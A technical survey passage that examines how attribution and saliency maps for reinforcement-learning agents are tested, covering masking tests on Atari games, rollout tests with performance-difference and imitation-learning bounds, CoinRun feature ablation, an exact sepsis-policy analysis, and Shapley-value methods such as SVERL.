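| Frostbite | Occlusion, grey squares | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Frostbite | Random map | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Changing the colour was enough to turn a map from much better than random into slightly worse than random. SARFA behaved similarly in Ms. Pac-Man. Using blurred instead of black circles raised its advantage score from −0.74 to 1.12 on the random-pixel test and lowered it from 1.70 to 0.23 on the black-pixel test. Breakout was an exception, where the versions of LIME did best on most measures and the scores varied most from state to state.

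The researchers interpret each map narrowly, as showing which objects' presence mattered. Much of the Ms. Pac-Man screen is black, so covering an object with a black square is like deleting it. This interpretation is reasonable, but the high scores are weak evidence for it. A map built with black squares marks where black changes the output, and a test with black pixels measures much the same reaction again. The map and the test would agree even if the network were responding to the blackness and not to the missing object.

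### Random maps and overvalued masks

In two of the sixteen combinations of game and measure, the random maps beat all the methods in the main comparison. In both cases, the measure was the advantage with random-pixel masking. The random maps scored 0.40 in Frostbite and 0.89 in Space Invaders, while the best methods scored 0.38 and 0.87. These margins are tiny compared with the spread between states, so it is fair to conclude only that the methods did no better than chance. The versions with grey squares and blurred circles did beat the random maps in both cases.

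The values that the agents gave to masked frames are a more serious problem. Some agents valued a completely masked frame, which shows nothing of the game, more highly than the real one. Huber and colleagues found this when they tried to rescale every insertion curve to run from 0 to 1, using $(x-b)/(t-b)$, where $b$ is the output on the masked frame and $t$ the output on the real one. If $b$ is larger than $t$, the denominator is negative and the rescaling flips the curve upside down. They dropped the rescaling because it made the scores vary wildly. Other agents gave masked frames large negative values, which explains the negative scores.

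The state-value scores in the table also suggest a problem. Each curve ends at 1 because the researchers divided by the value of the real frame, so an average of 5.65 in Frostbite suggests that the network assigned partly masked frames several times the value of the complete one. This counts as success in the insertion test, where any rapid rise in the output improves the score. But seeing only part of the screen is no good reason to predict five times the reward, and a rise of that size looks more like a reaction to strange images than recovered information.

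For the same reason, a method can score highly by seeking out such reactions. Møller and colleagues trained a second network to produce maps that directly maximise an image classifier's insertion and deletion scores. Its maps averaged 0.494 (insertion minus deletion) over four classifiers, against 0.422 for RISE. The scores depended on whether the test masked pixels with noise, black or blur, but the three methods compared this way kept the same ranking. However, the network had been trained with all three kinds of masking, and the classifier had not learned to handle any of them. The training could therefore favour pixels that matter in ordinary pictures, pixels that produce high outputs in masked ones, or both.

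### Scrambling the network's weights

A *parameter-randomisation check* avoids the choice that a masking test requires. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers. The experimenter randomises the output layer's weights, recomputes the attribution map, and then does the same for each earlier layer in turn. If the map stays much the same, it cannot reflect what the network learned.

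Huber and colleagues applied this test to their 1,000 states per game and compared the maps by pixel rank order, visual structure, and edge direction. Most methods passed. LIME's maps kept similar edges, probably because LIME divides a given frame into the same patches whatever the network's weights are.

The researchers tried two modifications to find out why the blur method's maps hardly responded to changes in the output layer. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, made the maps depend much more on the learned weights.

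The formula suggests an explanation. The output layer multiplies the signals $h$ from the layer before it by a table of weights $W$, so blurring a spot changes the logits by $W(h-h')$, and the blur method computes

$$S=\tfrac12\lVert W(h-h')\rVert^2.$$

If $W$ is random, the squared length still tends to be large where $h$ changed a lot and small where it changed little. The map can therefore keep its shape even though randomizing $W$ has removed the learned link between signals and actions. For a single action, the change depends on one row of $W$, and new random weights can make it larger, smaller or opposite in sign. The blur map therefore shows where blurring the picture changes $h$ better than it shows why the agent chose one action over another.

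Passing the check proves little by itself, because a map that showed only the network's reactions to black squares would also change when the weights changed. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check to find methods that do not work at all, not to rank the others.

### Tests of the tests

None of these results shows which test is right, because nobody knows what the Atari agents depend on. One way around this is to build a network whose dependencies are known. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this by setting the weights by hand instead of training them.

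Their main network looks at a picture with patches of several colours and reports which colour covers the most pixels. For each target colour $(R,G,B)$ it computes

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big),$$

where each $I$ is 1 if the pixel has exactly the right amount of red, green or blue and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers add up these ones for each colour. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters, all of them matter equally, and the background does not matter at all.

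In this form the network ignores any colour it does not recognise. Trained networks are less orderly, so Zhang and colleagues built a second version with extra channels that switch on at unrecognised colours and feed into the counting layers through random connections. Masking with such a colour then disrupts the count. They ranked a set of attribution methods by how well their maps matched the truth, ranked them again with each of three masking tests, and correlated each new ranking with the first. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The third test, Sensitivity-N, checks whether the total attribution of a group of pixels tracks the change in output when that group is removed.

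| Masking test | Unknown colours upset the network | Network ignores unknown colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

When unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, the insertion test's ranking was unrelated to the truth. This is direct evidence that such disturbance can ruin a test, because the two versions differ only in how they treat unfamiliar colours. Insertion reached only 0.42 even when these colours had no effect (right-hand column), so correcting for them would not be enough to make it reliable.

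The numbers do not carry over to Atari agents. The random connections are the designers' guess at how trained networks misbehave, and the designers acknowledge that a hand-built network does not fully resemble a trained one. But their experiments are also relevant to the grey and black squares. The true background colour in their pictures was a very dark grey, (20, 20, 20). Occlusion maps made with this colour passed the faithfulness test, while maps made with pure black, (0, 0, 0), failed it.

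### Planted cues

A less artificial approach is to train a network normally but give it a cue that it is likely to use. In the workshop version of their paper, Greydanus and colleagues present their hint-pixel experiment partly as a controlled check of this kind. They trained these agents to copy the expert whose moves the hints encoded, rather than to learn by trial and error. After three million frames, all the agents played at least as well as people, and the experimenters could not tell by watching them which had received useful hints and which had received random ones.

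Training an agent by imitation avoids a difficulty that Huber and colleagues raise about planted cues. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no ready-made set of labelled pictures to alter, and it is unclear how an agent that plans for later rewards should respond to a planted cue. An agent that copies an expert is close to a classifier whose labels are moves, so it can clearly use a cue that gives away the label.

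But a network may not use every useful cue. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. An agent given a hint pixel might likewise rely on the hint, the ball, or both. The map's brightness on the hint cannot show which, because the experiment is supposed to check the map. A more direct test would change the hint to a different move and see whether the agent follows it.

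*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) evaluates attributions on image classifiers with a planted backdoor, meaning that a small trigger pattern in the picture controls the prediction. The experimenter knows where the trigger is and can confirm its effect by adding or removing it.

However, planted cues are an easy test because they are small, decisive and in a known place. A method that finds them may still fail to rank several objects that all influence the same move, such as a ball and a paddle.

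### Preparing the network for masks

If the trouble is that the network has never seen masked inputs, an obvious correction is to show it some. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, train the model a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of the whole. They then test an explanation by removing a random selection of the features it marks, but never more than the same share. If an input has $n$ elements and the explanation marks $s$ of them, the fraction of marked elements removed is

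$$\alpha=\min\!\left(\alpha_0,\frac{\beta n}{s}\right),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the fraction the experimenter would otherwise have chosen. With $n=1{,}000$, $\beta=0.1$ and $s=400$, at most a quarter of the marked elements disappear. The further training uses random masks and not the explanation's own, so one adapted model serves for all the explanations. In remove-and-retrain, by contrast, the experimenter trains a new model for each explanation, and the shape of the removed area can give away the answer.

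Zheng and colleagues also evaluated their test. They took maps from an established method and replaced growing proportions of them with noise. If the original map was reasonably good, more noise should make it worse, so the correct order is known. They then checked whether each test recovered that order. The correlations below are for removing the marked features, where −1 means the order was correct and +1 means it was reversed.

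| Data and original map | Plain removal | Remove-and-retrain | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 images, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet images, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, both older tests ranked the noisier maps higher. This is probably because scattered holes disturb an image network more than a single compact hole does, so noise makes a map's marked features look more important than they are. F-Fidelity ranked the maps far better, though not perfectly. When the experimenters instead kept the marked features and removed the rest, all the tests ranked the maps for these images correctly. On a set of film-review sentences, plain removal already gave the correct order.

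These experiments covered images, time series and text. A game-playing agent would raise an extra difficulty, because the further training produces a different network and the test measures what that network depends on. A Pong agent that practises with parts of the screen missing may learn to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle or from earlier frames. Hiding the ball would then have little effect on the adapted agent, even if the original agent depended on it completely. Experimenters could check for this by comparing the two networks' action probabilities on ordinary frames, but matching probabilities would not rule it out, since two networks can choose the same moves using different information.

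## How do small changes to the input grow over a trajectory?

A recorded-state test can't show how much a changed output hurts the agent's performance, because the test never feeds that output back into the game. A *rollout test* lets the agent act on masked frames and measures the trajectory that follows. The loss in a rollout can be many times larger than one would expect from the errors on saved frames, and results from reinforcement-learning theory explain when this happens.

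### The masked agent as a new policy

The masked agent follows a new policy, $\pi_m(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid m(o(s)))$, where $o(s)$ is the game's ordinary observation in state $s$ and $m$ is the masking operation. If the network has a memory, the state must include the memory's contents, because a mask also changes what the network stores.

Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy from the start of the game. The *performance difference lemma* relates the returns of any two policies. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove it in an appendix and credit it to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). For the masked and original agents, it gives

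$$\eta(\pi_m)-\eta(\pi)=\sum_s\rho_{\pi_m}(s)\sum_a\pi_m(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $\rho_{\pi_m}(s)$ is the expected number of times the masked agent visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ assumes that the original agent chooses every action after $a$, so a move that lowers its expected score by two points has an advantage of −2.

The proof uses the definition of an action's advantage as the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})-V_\pi(s_t)$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one. When these terms are summed with discounting along the masked agent's trajectory, every $V_\pi$ except the first cancels, leaving the masked agent's return minus $V_\pi(s_0)$. The average of $V_\pi(s_0)$ over starting states is the original agent's return.

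### What saved frames leave out

The lemma is exact for any mask, but it requires the masked agent's state occupancy, which is generally unknown until someone runs that agent. A recorded-state test uses frames from normal play, so the most it can estimate is

$$L_\pi(\pi_m)=\eta(\pi)+\sum_s\rho_{\pi}(s)\sum_a\pi_m(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a),$$

where the original agent's occupancy $\rho_\pi$ has replaced $\rho_{\pi_m}$. Insertion and deletion tests measure even less than this. They record how far an output moved without weighting the change by its cost, so a mask that swaps two equally good moves can count as much as one that loses the ball.

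To find the error in $L_\pi$, Schulman and colleagues imagine both agents playing with the same random numbers. The agents visit the same states until their actions first differ, so the saved frames represent the masked agent's situation exactly up to that point. The advantage also accounts for the later consequences of this first difference, if the original policy chooses all the actions that follow. But the masked agent keeps choosing the actions, and its choices may differ again in states that the saved frames don't represent.

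If the two policies differ with probability at most $\alpha$ in every state, the chance that they have differed before step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. Adding up the possible error at each step gives

$$|\eta(\pi_m)-L_\pi(\pi_m)|\;\le\;\frac{4\alpha^2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}\;\le\;\frac{4\alpha^2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. The distance between the two sets of action probabilities in a state is half the sum of their absolute differences, and $\alpha$ is the largest such distance over all states. For example, if masking changes the probabilities of up, down and stay from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance in that state is 0.1.

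With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the tighter bound allows an error of up to $1.99A_{\max}$. The change in return estimated from saved frames is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)=2A_{\max}$, so the error could be about as large as the largest possible estimate. With $\alpha=0.001$, the error is at most $0.036A_{\max}$ and the estimate is at most $0.2A_{\max}$, so the estimate is more useful.

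Schulman and colleagues derived the bound for training, where an algorithm can keep each update small, and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates it for training language models. But an experimenter who covers the ball in Pong can't choose how much the policy changes. $\alpha$ is the maximum over all states, including ones the original agent never visits, so a 1% change on saved frames doesn't show that $\alpha$ is 1%. For an agent that always takes its top-scoring action, the distance in any state is either 0 or 1, so one changed move anywhere makes $\alpha$ equal to 1.

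*Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization* (2020) points out that action probabilities describe a single step, whereas state occupancy describes a long run. The estimate $L_\pi$ is sensible when the two policies have similar state occupancies. Experimenters can check this similarity in Pong by comparing the positions of the ball and paddles in masked and unmasked matches.

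### When the agent can recover

A game of 100 steps, worth one point each, shows how much depends on recovery. Masking changes the agent's action on 1% of steps, and each slip costs a point. If the agent repairs every slip at once, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 point. If it instead loses every step from the first slip onward, it loses step $t$ whenever it has slipped by then, and the expected loss is

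$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right)=37.2.$$

On frames saved from normal play, the mask changes the action 1% of the time in both cases.

Many agents would fall between these extremes. The middle column below assumes that an agent in trouble loses a point per step and has a one-in-five chance of recovering before each new step.

| Length of game | Every slip repaired at once | One-in-five chance of recovery | No recovery |
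|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 0.5 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| 100 steps | 1.0 | 4.6 | 37.2 |
| 200 steps | 2.0 | 9.4 | 114.3 |

The loss grows roughly in proportion to the length of the game when the agent recovers, but when it doesn't, doubling the length more than triples the loss in these examples.

The reason the agent fails to recover also matters. If a slip is irreversible in the game, even the original agent could not repair it, so the advantage of the slip already includes the loss of all the remaining points. The estimate from saved frames is then 0.01 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 50.5 points, which exceeds the true loss of 37.2 because it counts slips that would come after the game was already lost.

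In other cases the original agent could repair the slip immediately but the masked agent can't, perhaps because it plays unusual positions badly when part of its input is hidden. Each slip then has an advantage of only −1, so even a perfectly weighted test on saved frames estimates a loss of 1 point, while the true loss is still 37.2.

### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning study the same problem. A program trained to copy an expert from recordings practises only in states that the expert reaches, but its own mistakes then take it to states it never practised in. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the resulting bound on how much worse the program can do than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

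Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. If the copy $\hat\pi$ differs from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's states, and no step costs more than 1, the expected total costs $J$ over $T$ steps satisfy

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

The original agent corresponds to the expert and the masked agent to the copy, so $\epsilon$ is the fraction of actions that masking changes in a recorded-state test. For 100 steps and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is 100 points, which is the total for the whole game.

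Some problems do have quadratic growth, so no general argument can remove the square. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. If the program is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, their formula gives an expected 28.7 mistakes over 100 items when it must use its own predictions instead.

They also show that recovery can limit the extra cost. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon'$, where $\epsilon'$ is the error rate in the states that the *copy* visits. If the expert can return to normal states within a few steps, $u$ doesn't grow with $T$, but $\epsilon'$ can still be large. In the 100-step game where only the masked agent fails to recover, $u$ is 1 and $\epsilon'$ is 37.2%, even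 though the error rate on saved frames is 1%. Saved frames can therefore give the wrong answer even when the original agent recovers well.

DAgger trains an agent to copy an expert. It lets the copy play, records the states it reaches, and asks the expert for the correct action in each. Experimenters could test attributions in a similar way by saving frames from the masked agent's run, removing the mask, and recording what the original network would have done. If the masked agent and the original network disagree much more often on these frames than on frames from normal play, errors are probably compounding.

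How errors grow also depends on the kind of action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes errors as compounding less harmfully when actions are discrete, like moves in an Atari game. It also cites work in which a different training objective removed the harmful dependence on trajectory length. That objective doesn't protect an agent when its inputs are masked, because masking doesn't train the agent.

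The worst case is more severe with continuous actions, such as the forces a robot's motors apply. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that even in seemingly harmless tasks, an imitator's error when acting can, by some measures, exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. These results concern the worst case for trained imitators, and a stable industrial controller may correct small errors. They are still a reason not to infer that a robot would perform almost as well without a feature just because removing it changes the robot's actions only slightly on saved inputs.

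### Three sources of lost points

A rollout measures the total loss but not its cause. To divide it up, imagine a comparison policy $\bar\pi$ that lacks the hidden feature but is not otherwise disturbed. It averages the original agent's action probabilities over the values that the feature normally takes given what is still visible, which is what conditional removal tries to achieve. The total loss is then

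$$\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi_m)=\underbrace{[\eta(\pi)-L_\pi(\bar\pi)]}_{\text{missing information}}+\underbrace{[L_\pi(\bar\pi)-L_\pi(\pi_m)]}_{\text{unfamiliar input}}+\underbrace{[L_\pi(\pi_m)-\eta(\pi_m)]}_{\text{later states}}.$$

In Pong, the missing-information term is the score lost by choosing moves in ordinary positions without seeing the ball. The unfamiliar-input term is the additional score lost in those same positions because the network reacts to the mask itself. The later-states term covers every effect of the masked agent going on to play from different positions, some of them unfamiliar.

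A claim about *outcomes* concerns the return the agent would get without the feature, so the legitimate loss is $\eta(\pi)-\eta(\bar\pi)$. This loss includes the effects of the missing information, including those through later states, but excludes points the agent loses, immediately or much later, because the mask itself disturbed the network. For a claim about *behaviour* in ordinary states, none of the later losses matter.

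The later-states term therefore mixes real and artificial losses, as the 100-step game shows. Assume again that the original agent could repair any slip but the masked agent never recovers. Of the 1% of actions that change, 0.4 percentage points come from missing information and 0.6 from the network's reaction to the mask. The equation's terms are then 0.4, 0.6 and 36.2 points. The comparison policy, which slips on 0.4% of steps and also never recovers, would lose 17.8 points. So a little under half of the total loss is real, and most of that real loss is in the later-states term.

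Even a legitimate loss is specific to the agent tested. If the comparison policy reaches positions that the network never learned to handle, the lost points measure how much worse this agent does without the feature. Another agent, trained on those positions, might perform much better.

### Controls for a rollout test

One control is to mask the input for a single step. The experimenter restores the game to a saved state, masks the input for one move, and then lets the agent play on without the mask. The average change in return estimates the masked policy's advantage in ordinary states. Adding this up over the saved states, with the usual discounting, gives the sum of the missing-information and unfamiliar-input terms. Masking every step gives the total loss, so the difference between the two results is the later-states term.

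Schulman and colleagues use a similar procedure, the "vine" method, for training. They start several short runs from each chosen state along a trajectory, and they use the same random numbers in each run so that chance events don't obscure the effect of the action. The procedure requires a simulator that can return to a saved state. It can also require many simulated steps. In their Atari experiments, it used 400,000 per update, compared with 100,000 for the ordinary method.

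An experimenter can also mask a randomly chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the steps. This produces exactly the kind of mixed policy that Kakade and Langford analysed:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha\pi_m$$

For small $\alpha$, the change in return is proportional to $\alpha$ times the average advantage on the original policy's states, with a remainder of order $\alpha^2$. If the loss in return grows linearly with $\alpha$, saved frames are a good guide to the effect of masking. If the growth is clearly nonlinear, the effects of masked steps depend on one another.

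Returning control to the original agent after $k$ masked steps shows whether it can recover. The recovery proof by Ross and colleagues has the same structure. One policy acts for $t$ steps before the expert takes over, and the proof adds up the extra cost of each further step the first policy takes before the switch.

In the 100-step game, masking only the first step creates a 1% chance of a slip. The average loss is 1 point if slips are irreversible, because a slip then puts all 100 points at risk, but only 0.01 points if the original agent can repair the slip. After ten masked steps, the average losses are 9.1 points without repair and 0.5 points with it. The loss with repair is about five times the 0.1 points expected if each of the ten steps were masked on its own, because the masked agent failed to recover from slips while it was in control.

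None of these timing controls distinguishes the effect of missing information from the effect of unfamiliar input. To separate the two, the experimenter can also mask an irrelevant feature of the same size, such as a patch of empty background in Pong as large as the square covering the ball. If both masks lower the score by the same amount, the drop is little evidence that the ball mattered.

This control has two weaknesses. The network may react more strongly to a square near the paddle than to one in a corner, and a feature that looks irrelevant may matter, as the displayed score did in Amidar. Subtracting one loss from the other can also mislead. In the 100-step game, an irrelevant mask that caused only the 0.6% of artificial slips would reduce the score by 25.1 points. Subtracting this from the total loss of 37.2 leaves 12.1 points for the feature, although its legitimate loss is 17.8.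 The difference is too small because some steps would be lost to either cause, and the total counts them only once.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) ran a rollout test without altering the images the agent saw. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. The agent had no memory, saw one frame at a time, and failed about 1 level in 200.

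The researchers computed attributions from a hidden layer of the network to its value estimate and grouped them into a few features. One feature appeared to detect buzzsaws and another enemies moving left. Each corresponded to a direction $v$ in the layer's activations, the numbers that the layer passes on. To blind the agent to a feature, they changed the next layer's weights so that the network first multiplied those activations by

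$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This removes whatever part of the activations points along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

They then let each agent play 10,000 levels and recorded which object caused each failure. The table gives the percentage of levels failed.

| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
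|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Counting failures by cause works as a control. Removing the buzzsaw feature multiplied buzzsaw failures by 34 and left the others about the same or slightly lower. If the edit had just disrupted the network, the agent should have hit all kinds of objects more often, so this is strong evidence that the agent used the feature to avoid buzzsaws. The other edit was less precise, since failures from enemies moving right rose eightfold. Hilton and colleagues note that enemies can change direction, which may explain part of that increase.

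As an upper comparison, the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible but still able to destroy the player, and the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of that increase in failures. When the researchers repeated the editing, they could not exceed roughly 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities, and they concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Attribution had therefore identified an important feature but not everything the agent used.

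The comparison measures more than the effect of missing information. A frame with an invisible buzzsaw looks like an ordinary frame with a clear path, so it gives the agent false information. An agent that knew it could not see buzzsaws might jump more cautiously. The edited agent receives normal frames, but removing part of a layer's output can still give later layers unfamiliar activations. Failure rates for other objects stayed steady, which suggests that the buzzsaw edit caused little disturbance of this kind.

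Hilton and colleagues also found natural examples of brief errors with different outcomes. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent moved too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it. In another level, the network mistook the agent's own figure for a buzzsaw, and its estimated chance of success fell from 94% to 85% for one step. This mistake was too short to affect the agent's behaviour. A test on saved frames can't show which error leads to a crash, so it could easily give the harmless one a high score.

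### An exact calculation for sepsis treatment

Most rollout tests use a limited number of games, so their results have sampling error. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) calculated the effects exactly for a small medical simulation. COOL-MC connects a trained policy to a model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of events in a random process.

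The simulation is a benchmark built from about 17,000 records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It has 717 states and 25 treatments, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy chooses a treatment based on 47 measurements of the patient. It achieved a survival probability of 87.51%, the highest possible in this simulation. The worst possible policy would achieve 63.3%, so removing a feature can lower the survival probability by at most 24.2 percentage points.

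Gross removed one feature at a time by zeroing all the weights that connect it to the network's first layer. COOL-MC then rebuilt the *Markov chain*, which lists the probability of moving from each state to every other under the altered policy, and the model checker recomputed survival. The calculation covers every possible trajectory, weighted by its probability, and includes the later effects of each changed treatment.

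Survival fell most when Gross removed the feature recording how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross also ran a permutation test, which shuffles one measurement among the states and records how often the chosen treatment changes. It ranked the same feature first in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy relies mainly on earlier doses rather than the patient's changing condition, and may have learned a simple rule for continuing or adjusting the last treatment.

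The calculation is exact, but it still doesn't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of unfamiliar input. Cutting the connections has the same effect as feeding the network a zero, which is itself a value. If the network receives raw doses, a zero means that the patient had no fluid, even when the other 46 measurements come from patients who had a lot. That combination may never have appeared in the policy's training data.

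Unfamiliar later states are less of a concern because the original policy's Markov chain already reaches all 717 states. The altered policy can differ only in how often it visits each one.

The claim that the policy neglects the patient's condition is also stronger than the test supports. Many of the measurements probably overlap, since blood pressure and markers of organ function tend to worsen together. Removing any one of them might do little harm because the others contain much of the same information, even if the policy depends on them as a group. Removing all the measurements of the patient's condition at once would be a better test.

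One could also compute $\rho_\pi$, $A_\pi$ and therefore $L_\pi$ for a Markov chain of this size without sampling. This would give the exact later-states term for every feature. Gross reports only the total change in survival.

### The case for fixed observations

In *BXRL*, Rachum and colleagues argue for measuring behaviour on a fixed set of observations, without rollouts. They define a behaviour as any number that can be computed from the policy. For example, a measure of tailgating is the average probability that the agent does not slow down, across observations in which a car is close to the one ahead.

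This has three practical advantages. The experimenter doesn't have to run a compute-intensive simulation for every evaluation. Chance events in the game add no variance to the result. And because the observations stay the same when the policy changes, the measure depends on the network's parameters only through its outputs, so the experimenter can differentiate it and, for instance, use gradient methods to trace the behaviour back to particular training experiences. Rachum and colleagues argue for these advantages but do not implement an explanation method.

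The researchers demonstrate the idea with a simulated driver and a measure of collision behaviour. They took six observations in which the agent steered left, steered right or accelerated and crashed two steps later, and measured the average probability that it would repeat those actions. This needs no new rollouts, but the researchers knew the actions were dangerous only because earlier runs had ended in crashes.

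Fixed observations are well suited to claims about what an agent does in specified situations, but they don't support claims about return. Rachum and colleagues deliberately exclude consequences from their definition of behaviour. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues instead that an explanation should preserve reward, because matching an agent's actions explains the neural network more than the agent and can misplace the attribution when reward is what matters.

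The choice of observations can also distort a comparison between policies. In an example from *BXRL*, one driver overtakes when the car ahead is 20 metres away and another waits until 10 metres. A measure based only on observations at 20 metres would suggest that the second driver rarely overtakes. Masking can cause the same problem if it shifts where an agent performs a manoeuvre, because the agent may seem to have stopped performing it.

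Rachum and colleagues suggest correcting for such differences by reweighting the observations according to how often each policy encounters them. For a masked agent, this would bring an estimate from saved frames closer to the result of a rollout. But reweighting can't supply states missing from the saved frames, and an agent's actions are most likely to be arbitrary in those states.

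## Can a feature be removed without leaving familiar states?

The comparison policy $\bar\pi$ has no access to one feature, but building it requires no masked inputs. To hide the ball in Pong, for example, an experimenter collects frames from normal play that match the current one in everything except the ball, runs the network on each unaltered frame, and averages the action probabilities. Because every frame comes from normal play, the network never receives an unfamiliar image.

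Beechey, Smith and Şimşek developed this idea into a framework called SVERL in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), and Beechey and colleagues extended it in 2025. SVERL removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs but only part of the problem of unfamiliar states. It also gives attributions a meaning that some researchers reject.

### Dividing credit among features

Removing features one at a time can miss those that duplicate each other, like the overlapping measurements in the sepsis simulation. Shapley values address this by covering every possible combination of visible features.

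Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Beechey and colleagues illustrate them with a parliament of 100 members, where parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a majority to pass. If the parties join a coalition one by one in random order, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so all three receive a credit of 1/3 despite their different sizes.

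In an attribution, the players are the $n$ features in a set $\mathcal F$. Let $v(C)$ be the quantity to explain when only the features in $C$ are visible. The credit of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq\mathcal F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the visible set $C$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. With two features, the formula reduces to the average of two differences:

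$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]$$

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions: the credits add up to $v(\mathcal F)-v(\varnothing)$, interchangeable features get equal credit, a feature that never changes $v$ gets no credit, and the credits for a weighted sum of games are the weighted sum of the credits. The theorem guarantees a fair division of $v$, but it doesn't determine how to compute $v$ when some features are hidden, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

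### Filling in the hidden values

A trained network needs a value for every input, so the experimenter has to fill in the hidden ones. *Conditional removal* averages the network's output $f$ over the values that normally accompany the visible features $x_C$:

$$v(C)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_C=x_C\big]$$

*Marginal removal* draws the hidden features $X_{\bar C}$ from the data without regard to the visible ones:

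$$v(C)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_C,X_{\bar C})\big]$$

Suppose a good Pong agent keeps its paddle roughly level with an approaching ball. If the ball's position is removed while the paddle is visible near the top, conditional removal mostly fills in positions near the top. Marginal removal fills in positions from any moment of any match, including ones at the bottom, which the agent would rarely see with its paddle near the top. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent.

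Marginal removal is easier to compute and more common in software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, use it by default. Before SVERL, researchers applied the SHAP package directly to policies and value functions, including some for controlling traffic signals and power grids. Beechey and colleagues object that these studies implicitly assumed that features were independent and did not establish what the resulting numbers meant for an agent.

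### A policy with hidden features

SVERL uses conditional removal. When an agent in state $s$ can see only the feature values $s_C$, its action probabilities become

$$\pi_C(a\mid s)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(a\mid s').$$

The weight $p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)$ is the fraction of the original agent's time in states matching $s_C$ that it spends in $s'$. If three states match, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the agent goes up in them with probabilities 1, 0 and 0.5, the policy with hidden features goes up with probability 0.6.

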